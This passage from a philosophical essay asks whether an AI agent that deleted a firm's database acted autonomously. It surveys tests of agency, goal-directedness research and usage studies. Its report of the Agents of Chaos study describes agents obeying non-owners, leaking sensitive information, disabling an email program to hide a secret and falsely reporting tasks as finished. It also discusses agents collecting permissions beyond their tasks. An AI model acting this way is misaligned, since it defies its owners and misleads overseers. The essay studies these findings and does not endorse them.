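A better test is whether the system still pursues the subgoal when it no longer helps with the assigned goal. The firm could tell a copy of the agent that keeping the database costs nothing. If the copy then leaves it alone, the deletion was probably an unpredicted means to the manager's end. Some subgoals are harder to classify because they help with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses work by writers such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who call these convergent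 instrumental goals. Acquiring resources is a standard example. An agent that asks for more permissions in every job may seem to seek power for its own sake, even if it uses them only to finish each job. It would be more worrying if the agent kept collecting permissions after the work was done.

People's means can turn into ends too. Someone who saves for a house may be unable to stop saving years after buying it, and may hate the compulsion. Likewise, an agent's subgoal could stop serving the goal people gave it without becoming the agent's own. It might be a goal that nobody endorses, including the agent.

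*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* avoids this difficulty by treating an agent as autonomous only if it has no mandate that someone can revoke. People can write an agent's goals and then give up all authority over them, and being able to switch the agent off doesn't count as keeping that authority. If the firm closed down and left the agent running, with nobody entitled to change its instructions, the agent would become autonomous under this rule while still working to lower the firm's bill. The rule may help decide who is in charge, but it doesn't make the lower bill matter to the agent.

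### What each side would need to know

The accounts require different facts about a system before they can count one of its goals as its own.

| Account | The goal can be the system's own only if | What someone would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Popa | It isn't a sub-goal of what people built the system to do | What the designers wanted, and whether the goal persists when it no longer serves that |
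| Biological | It grows out of the system's need to keep itself in existence | Whether the system maintains itself, and what it would lose by failing |
| Historical, such as Mele's | The system can give it up, or arranged for itself that it can't | How the goal arose in training, and whether the system can revise it |
| Structural, such as Frankfurt's | The system wants this goal to move it | Whether some state inside it endorses the goal and affects what it does, beyond producing words of approval |

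The biological question is easy to answer for the cloud agent, because the agent doesn't maintain itself. Answering the historical question requires records that the agent's developer may have but the firm almost certainly doesn't. Answering the structural question requires experiments on the model itself, and even a complete history of its training wouldn't be enough. If the records showed that the developer had deliberately trained the agent to be cautious, a follower of Mele would count this against the caution being the agent's own, while a follower of Frankfurt would still want to know whether the agent now endorses it.

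## Why a proof that machines could be autonomous does not settle the case of one machine

Suppose the manager answers the owner's doubts by sending an article in which a philosopher argues that an AI could govern itself. Even if the owner finds the argument convincing, it doesn't show that the firm's agent governs itself, let alone that it did so when it deleted the database.

### Which claims follow from which

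If the agent deleted the database autonomously on Friday evening, then, as configured that evening, it was capable of acting autonomously. If it was capable of that, then it is possible for a machine to act autonomously. An act claim therefore entails a system claim about the same time, and a system claim entails a possibility claim. The time matters because a system claim that was true on Friday may be false now if the firm added an approval rule on Monday.

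"Autonomous" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. If the manager means only that nobody supervised the deletion, it follows only that machines can work unsupervised, which was not in dispute.

Neither step works in reverse. Some people can swim the English Channel, but it doesn't follow that a particular neighbour can. Even if she can, and she crossed to France last Tuesday, she may have taken the ferry.

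A proof that no machine could be autonomous would also refute the manager's claims about the agent and the deletion. But a proof that this agent isn't autonomous would not refute the claim that machines could be.

### Where the second premise comes from

An argument that a particular system is autonomous typically has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything organised in way F is autonomous.
2. This system is organised in way F.
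3. Therefore, this system is autonomous.

F stands for whatever a theory of autonomy requires, such as the ability to endorse one's own desires. Philosophers can defend the first premise by thinking about real or imaginary cases. If they also show that a machine could be organised in way F, they have established that a machine could be autonomous. But the second premise is about the agent in the firm's account, so someone has to examine that agent to find out whether the premise is true. Similarly, a medical textbook defines diabetes, but a doctor needs a blood test to find out whether a patient has it.

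List accepts this division of labour and offers the three conditions for free will as a checklist for assessing each system. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) asks for an argument of the same form about consciousness. He says that anyone who thinks language models are conscious should name a feature, show that the models have it, and show that a system with that feature is probably conscious.

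One possible source of evidence is a model's own report. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded that the company's model LaMDA was sentient, relying heavily on its statements that it was. Chalmers describes a test in which Reed Berkowitz put one of Lemoine's questions to another model, GPT-3, after adding the word "not". In some runs GPT-3 agreed that it wasn't sentient, and in another it replied that it was. This is good evidence that GPT-3's reports were unreliable, but Berkowitz didn't test LaMDA, so the result counts against Lemoine only if it carries over to LaMDA. Chalmers also objects more generally that LaMDA had learned from a huge amount of text in which people discuss consciousness. Its reports would therefore be weak evidence even if they never varied.

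### Designs and machines

Many arguments for the possibility claim describe a machine that nobody has built. In a paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) discusses Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree had replied that a machine that thinks for itself might be possible in principle, but that none of the machines built or planned at the time seemed to be one.

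Turing agreed with Hartree, but added that the engine might have had the property in a sense. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any digital machine that had the property. Someone would have to check whether a particular machine meets each of these conditions. An Analytical Engine with a program for printing tide tables would only have printed tide tables, even if it had enough storage and speed.

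Turing also remarks that philosophers like to discuss "abstract machines", which can't malfunction because they are mathematical fictions. Real agents do malfunction. For example, an engineer might design the firm's agent to weigh the risks before every deletion, but a bug might make it skip that step whenever a list of databases runs to a second page. A philosopher who studied only the design, even if they understood it correctly, could wrongly conclude that the agent always weighs the risks.

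*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) compares a theoretical model of agency with a real system, the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023. These are characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each one runs on ChatGPT and starts with a paragraph about its job and relationships. The paper finds the factors that influence the characters' actions "quite similar" to those in its theoretical model. However, this similarity isn't enough to show that the characters have agency if the parts that differ are the ones that matter. Park and colleagues compare the characters to animated Disney characters and deny that their behaviour implies genuine agency. Their denial doesn't settle the matter either, since people can be wrong about what they have built.

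### Block's lookup-table machine

A system can also behave exactly as an autonomous one would but be organised very differently. Block gave the classic example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), though his subject was intelligence. In it, a large team of programmers lists every hour-long typed conversation in which one of the two participants always replies sensibly. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. To give their machine a consistent personality, the programmers might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

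When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that start with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that start with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could chat sensibly for an hour about anything.

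A similar table could run the firm's cloud account. For every possible state of the account, programmers would write down the command and log entry that a thoughtful bookkeeper would produce. The machine would keep a database labeled "tax records" and log an explanation, without weighing whether to delete it. It would have operational autonomy, since nobody would need to supervise it. But if self-government requires a system to work out what to do from its own reasons, the machine doesn't govern itself, however sensible its decisions are.

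Block's argument is not meant to count against every machine that people design. Block argues that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did much to produce it. The table machine is different because when it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that exact pun.

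A more practical objection is that nobody could build the table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The firm's agent therefore can't be a complete table, but Block's example still shows that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee organisation.

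Real systems can do something similar on a smaller scale, by memorising many answers and working out others. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that neural networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, which have no principle to learn. They argue that language models do more than this, because they can also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats whether such models work by lookup as a question about the systems themselves, and gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't provide the answer to 13 × 12. One can therefore learn something about how a system works by asking for answers that a table would be unlikely to contain.

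Passing a test for an ability doesn't always show that a machine has it. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) points out that Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, could pass such a task if the table held the right responses. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right, someone still has to examine the behaviour of the machine in question.

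### The same model in another configuration

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Two exact copies of a language model have the same narrow abilities, so researchers, unlike psychologists, can apply what they learn about the inside of one copy to all the others. But many results about agents concern wide abilities. A laboratory might find that an agent can keep a resolution for a month if it can save notes. If a firm's agent can't save notes, the finding doesn't apply to it, even if both agents use the same model.

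Under Ferreira's rule about mandates, the evidence that a particular system is autonomous might even be a contract. If one car's owner can override the trip, and an identical car's owner has kept no authority over how it pursues its goals, only the second car would be autonomous.

### Abilities that go unused

The encyclopedia also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from doing it now. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability.

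The firm's agent may have the general ability to weigh the risk of losing records against the savings. But it lacked the specific ability to do so on Friday if its tools showed only what each database cost. Even if it had the information it needed, it might not have used it. A bookkeeper who is able to judge invoices can still approve the last twenty without reading them. To show that she approved a particular invoice for her own reasons, one would need to know something about how she handled that invoice.

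A single success doesn't prove much about ability either. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it, but only in the weak sense that people can do whatever they actually do. Alfred Mele calls this a simple ability, and contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. When the agent spared the one database that mattered, it might have had only the simple ability to do so.

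### What a model is able to do

These distinctions come from work on people, who can try to do things. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt them to models. Roughly, they propose that a model has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model counts as trying, whether or not it has a will, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task.

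To see why they include trying, suppose that Kevin sorts a hundred vases into genuine Ming vases and forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the labels, or he may be separating out the shabbier vases, which happen to be the forgeries, and in either case he isn't detecting forgeries. He could also be an expert who does badly because the room is dark, so neither success nor failure alone shows whether he can detect forgeries.

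Harding and Sharadin suggest a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would give the same answer if the user changed 23 to 24, so it isn't adding. If the cloud agent is deciding carefully, the label on a database should affect its decision, but the order in which the provider lists the databases shouldn't.

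Researchers have found real models that get right answers by the wrong method. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT did much worse on new examples they wrote so that simple shortcuts, such as checking whether the sentences share many words, would give the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and treat its prompt and the surrounding software as background conditions. On their proposal, a model has a capability if there are *some* conditions in which it would reliably succeed when it tried. So "this model can keep to a plan for a month" could be true because of a memory tool that the firm never installed. To make a claim about the system, an evaluator has to fix the conditions to those in the firm's account, which the proposal allows.

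Success is also easier to define for addition than for self-government. Evaluators who follow Frankfurt would look for different things than evaluators who follow Kant. Harding and Sharadin accept that a purely behavioural test can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and that evaluators may then have to look inside the model.

### How much a passed test is worth

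Bayes' rule tells people how far to change their minds when they get new evidence. Suppose the owner thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that the firm's agent is self-governing. An evaluator gives it a test that 90% of self-governing systems pass, but that 50% of other systems pass too. If the agent passes, the new probability is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31.

The agent probably isn't self-governing, even though it passed a test that nearly all self-governing systems pass. If it passed a stricter test, one that only 10% of systems that aren't self-governing pass, the same calculation would give a probability of 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, that it is self-governing. The table shows why, using 100 imaginary systems, 20 of which are self-governing.

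| | Pass easy test | Fail easy test | Pass strict test | Fail strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 self-governing systems | 18 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 80 other systems | 40 | 40 | 8 | 72 |
| Probability of self-government | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how much more often self-governing systems pass than other systems do. They pass the easy test 1.8 times as often and the strict one nine times as often, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If the other systems were all like Block's machine and passed every behavioural test as often as self-governing ones, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would be no evidence of self-government. Taking the easy test twice would help only if the second result didn't depend on the same trick as the first.

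The starting probability also matters. If the owner were certain that no machine could govern itself, that probability would be 0 and no test could raise it. A convincing argument that a machine could govern itself removes that obstacle, but doesn't show whether the starting probability should be 0.2 or 0.02. Starting from 0.02, even a pass on the strict test raises the probability only to about 0.16.

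Nobody knows the real pass rates, because there is no collection of machines that everyone agrees are self-governing. Researchers who study consciousness have the same problem. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) starts from the same prior for each system and uses likelihood ratios to measure how strongly various indicators support consciousness in it. It finds strong evidence of consciousness in chickens and very strong evidence in humans, but it tentatively endorses only such comparisons, not the final probabilities.

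Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a Bayesian model that combines degrees of confidence in theories of consciousness with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, its results ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the model is and is not an empirical estimate. People's confidence in each theory affected the results as much as their reading of the evidence, so people who disagree about the first premise won't reach agreement by examining a system more closely. The same is probably true of autonomy.

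### Arguments that no machine could be autonomous

If no machine could be autonomous, it follows that the firm's agent isn't. But sceptics usually defend the general claim by naming something that machines lack, and they need to show that the machine in question lacks it. On whether language models are conscious, Chalmers asks sceptics, like believers, to argue in two steps. The sceptics must name a feature that the models lack and show that a system without it probably isn't conscious.

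The features vary in how many machines they exclude. If consciousness required carbon-based biology, no silicon machine could be conscious, and checking a particular machine would be easy. Some sceptics say instead that language models have no senses or bodies. That may be true of a text-only model, but Chalmers points out that other models take in images or control robots. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about robots applies only to machines with a built-in value they can't get rid of, so anyone who uses it against the firm's agent has to show that the agent has one. We would also have to check whether the agent fits a German court's general statement about what AI can do, which the court made in a dispute over an AI that its developer named as an inventor.

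People may also take a failure to show that a machine is autonomous as proof that it isn't. Turing notes that Hartree avoided this mistake. Hartree didn't claim that the early machines were unable to think for themselves, only that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe they could. Turing also gives an example of something that exists but that he thought observers would fail to find. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that followed fixed rules to answer any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

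If nobody has tested the agent, the owner's probability should stay at 0.2. If the agent failed one of the tests in the table, that is strong evidence of absence, and the probability should fall to 0.05 or 0.03. But these lower figures assume that self-governing systems fail only 10% of the time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against concluding from a single failed item that a model lacks a capability, since the question may have been ambiguous or the software may have misread the model's answer. Block also mentions that an intelligent machine might act stupidly because its programming makes it believe that acting intelligently isn't in its interest.

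### Who has to prove what

Nobody can examine every system in full, so people need a default assumption. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the hypothesis that a language model only retrieves answers from memory, then looking for evidence against it. They compare this to Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against crediting an animal with a complex mental process when a simpler one would explain its behaviour. Under such a rule, the manager has to produce evidence that the agent governs itself before the owner has to respond.

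A good theory can shift the burden of proof. Suppose philosophers agreed that some kind of organisation was enough for self-government, and engineers confirmed that the firm's model had it. The owner could no longer just say that nobody had proved anything about this particular copy, and would have to point to something in its configuration that made a difference. Similarly, courts assume, as List notes, that adults normally control what they do, and make an exception for someone who was sleepwalking. But this assumption rests on long experience with people, and we have no comparable experience with machines.

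The right default also depends on what someone wants to do with the answer. At a probability of 0.31, it may be sensible to take an easy precaution in case the agent's goals matter morally. It would be much harder to justify excusing the manager on the grounds that the agent governed itself, when it probably didn't. Chandaria and colleagues write that wrongly crediting machines with consciousness may lead people to divert resources from humans and animals and restrict the monitoring that keeps AI systems safe, while wrongly denying it may cause suffering on a huge scale.

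A burden of proof can also fall on someone who can't meet it. The firm can copy its account and run tests, but it usually can't inspect the model's parameters or training records. If whoever claims autonomy always had to prove it, a developer who preferred the answer "no" could get it by keeping those records private.

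## Testing a particular system for autonomy

Researchers have devised many tests for what they call autonomy or agency, and a firm could run some of them on a copy of its cloud account. Lassiter and Bent sort such tests under five headings, including goal-directed behaviour and autonomy, which they define as the capacity to operate without external guidance. They found no standard collection of the methods, so two developers who say they have tested their agents' autonomy may have measured quite different things.

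### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test in which, roughly, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its price to maximise profit meets this condition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may stop the water as well as a valve would, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

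Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If a tester makes the floor icier, so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap. The mouse passes the test if it finds out about the ice and starts choosing left, and fails if it still chooses right, even though right was the best choice before the change.

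The tester can then separate the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. To do this, the tester makes sure the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

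Similarly, they say that a trained policy, such as the rule a game-playing program has learned by the end of reinforcement learning, generally isn't an agent, although the process that trained it is. If someone swaps the program's left and right buttons after training, it will keep pressing the old ones and walk into walls, because its parameters no longer change. Training it again with the buttons swapped would produce a different policy.

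A language-model agent is harder to classify because, although its parameters are fixed too, it can read about a change. If the firm told a copy of its agent that the cloud provider now charges $5,000 to delete a database, the copy would probably leave the database alone. Testers might disagree about whether the agent had adapted its policy or had applied the same policy, which already covered fees, to a new input.

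MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the test on related grounds. Someone has to label each variable by hand as either an ordinary event or a mechanism that governs events, and the test gives only a yes or no. Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer depends on whether one includes the process that created a system. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. That is a good reply for thermostats, but testers of the firm's agent would have to agree on the labels before they started. If the agent then passed, they would know that it was pursuing a goal in the functional sense, but not whether the goal was its own.

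### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a score instead of a yes or a no, so they measure how well Dennett's intentional stance works for a given system. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The tester writes the suspected goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number, and calculates

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log π′(D | s<sub>D</sub>) − log(1/n<sub>D</sub>) ) ]

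Here π is the system's actual policy, D is a decision, s<sub>D</sub> is what the system has observed when making it, and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options it has. The tester compares π with a set of hypothetical policies π′, one for each level of success at U, each as random as it can be while achieving that level. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does, averaged over the system's actual behavior.

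Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The imaginary policy that predicts the mouse best also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. With natural logarithms, the accuracy of that prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing has an accuracy of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its movements are equally predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues describe a small change to the formula that would make this last mouse's score negative.

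They also calculated MEG for simulated agents that crossed a small grid to reach a target beside a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the agents' MEG score for reaching it fell, even though every agent behaved optimally. This makes sense because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. If nearly anything an agent did in the firm's account would lower the bill, a lower bill on Monday would be poor evidence that the agent had tried to lower it.

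The MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes the tester looks at. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. The score may also be misleadingly low if the tester overlooks the outcome the system is aiming at. Calculating MEG may take too much computing for large problems, and MacDermott and colleagues ran only small experiments.

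Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese in a maze might want that piece, any cheese, or cheese and olives but not cheese alone, and its path may fit all of these. If there are two mice and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Looking inside the mouse would not solve the problem, because researchers would still have to decide which internal states are directed at which goal.

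This is a strong argument against the idea that a test could find the one correct description of a system's goal, but it is weaker against comparing two definite descriptions. "Cut the bill" and "cut the bill without losing records that anyone needs" both predict that the firm's agent will shut down idle servers, but they differ on what it will do with a database labeled "tax records". What the agent does with that database is an objective matter, even if many finer descriptions would fit the result.

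### Comparing effort with ability

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or may be able to do it and not make the effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

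(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

A system that does its best scores 1, even if its best isn't very good.

Everitt and colleagues tested models with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the first task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements contained random errors of around 10%. To test how well each model could measure, they separately asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made similar errors and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

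Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated builder's towers averaged 16.8 cm and the model's real towers averaged 16.2 cm, the model's score would be (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

In the second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The fourth was the same, but the model had to measure the blocks first. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks, in March and April 2025.

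Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involved measuring was so small that it may have been due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

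To check whether the models had lost track of a longer task rather than slacked, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so the length of the conversation was not the main problem. A model may also have been balancing the task against something it had learned in training, such as keeping its answers short. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and say that they measured only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt.

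A high score is no evidence of self-government, because a model that scores 1 is using its full ability to pursue a goal that someone else gave it. A system with its own values might well score lower, just as a bookkeeper might go home for dinner instead of staying until midnight to find another saving.

### Looking for a map inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that testers need to examine a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move through mazes drawn in text, one step at a time.

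The model chose the best move less often in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the exit every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the exit in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. Someone who assumed that the model was aiming only for the exit would have missed its tendency to pick up keys.

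Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, which are small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the exit. They also recovered plans several moves long. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. Its moves were broadly consistent with the recovered map.

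A probe can pick up information that a model contains but doesn't use, so the match between the map and the moves only partly shows that the model uses the map. Better evidence would come from altering the map inside the model and checking whether the model then heads for the wrong square. Such experiments are possible. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a model trained on the board game Othello, which found an internal picture of the board that affected the moves the model predicted.

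These methods test whether a system has the beliefs and plans that functionalists look for. They would be relevant to self-government only if researchers used them to find something like a principle the model accepts, and such a principle is much harder to define than the position of an exit.

### How long people leave an agent alone

Operational autonomy is easier to study, because companies already record how people use their agents. In the study that found experienced users approving actions automatically more often, Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people's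 habits and the product also contributed to it.

Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic thinks this is because beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. This is some evidence that it can tell when to involve a person, though Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

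Other customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million actions by such agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic acknowledges that turn length alone is a poor measure of autonomy, since a faster model would finish sooner and seem less autonomous. The counts of approvals and interruptions don't have this flaw. A more serious concern is that Claude produced many of the classifications, and that Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff check an agent's work later. The figures for Claude Code are therefore more reliable than those for other agents. But the figures are averages over many configurations, so the firm would need its own agent's logs to find out how often anyone supervised the agent.

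### What task length measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the "time horizons" of AI agents, which people often mistake for a measure of autonomy. Its staff pay skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and plot how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for the professionals. The agent's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes professionals when METR predicts that the agent has a 50% chance of completing it.

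METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems also doesn't count as completing a thousand-hour task.

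*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, up from about five hours for the previous version. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests contained few tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that were at least eight hours long, but it had timed people on only five of those 31.

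In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff didn't find any of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

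The exact figures are open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A LessWrong writer, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model.

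Even a perfectly accurate horizon would measure capability rather than self-direction. An agent could have a one-month horizon and never start a task unless someone told it to. METR's staff choose the task, write the instructions and decide what counts as success. No agent can consult anyone during the test, so a difference between two agents' horizons reflects the difficulty of the tasks they can complete, not how much supervision they had.

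An agent has to direct how it works to finish a twelve-hour task. It must choose hundreds of steps, notice its mistakes and return to the plan after a setback. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can do difficult, well-specified work unsupervised. But the agent's goal is still derived, and the horizon doesn't show how much people actually let an agent do. Anthropic points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours when even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, though it adds that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

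### Six agents on two chat servers

In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, researchers gave six AI agents more freedom than most companies would. They set the agents up with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to a chat server and a virtual computer that ran day and night. The agent could run almost any command on that computer and rewrite the files that held its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, and some deliberately tried to make things go wrong.

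Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and used up computing resources in endless loops. One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. They also behaved well at times, for instance by refusing to help someone send emails under a false name.

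The software gave the agents two ways to start work without a person. It prompted them every half hour to go through a checklist they could edit, and it could run tasks at set times. An agent could have used these to give itself a list of jobs and work through it for days. *Agents of Chaos* reports that the agents did this very rarely or not at all. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously, and people initiated most of what they did.

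The paper places the agents at L2 rather than L3 on Mirsky's scale because they couldn't reliably tell when to hand a task over to a person. For example, the agent that disabled its email program could have told its owner that it had no way to delete the message. Getting stuck and waiting doesn't count as a handover.

The evidence for this placement has weaknesses. Scheduled tasks often failed to run because of software bugs, so the agents may have seemed less inclined to start tasks on their own than they were. The researchers acknowledge this, but say they still saw no unprompted use of the schedules after fixing the software. Also, trying to break a system shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. The agents sometimes passed suspicious emails to their owners, which looks like the kind of handover L3 requires. The placement therefore depends on how reliably they did this, and the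 study wasn't designed to measure that.

In this configuration, the two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do. METR measured a twelve-hour time horizon for the same model, so with the right instructions it could probably have completed a long and difficult programming task.

### What a convincing case would contain

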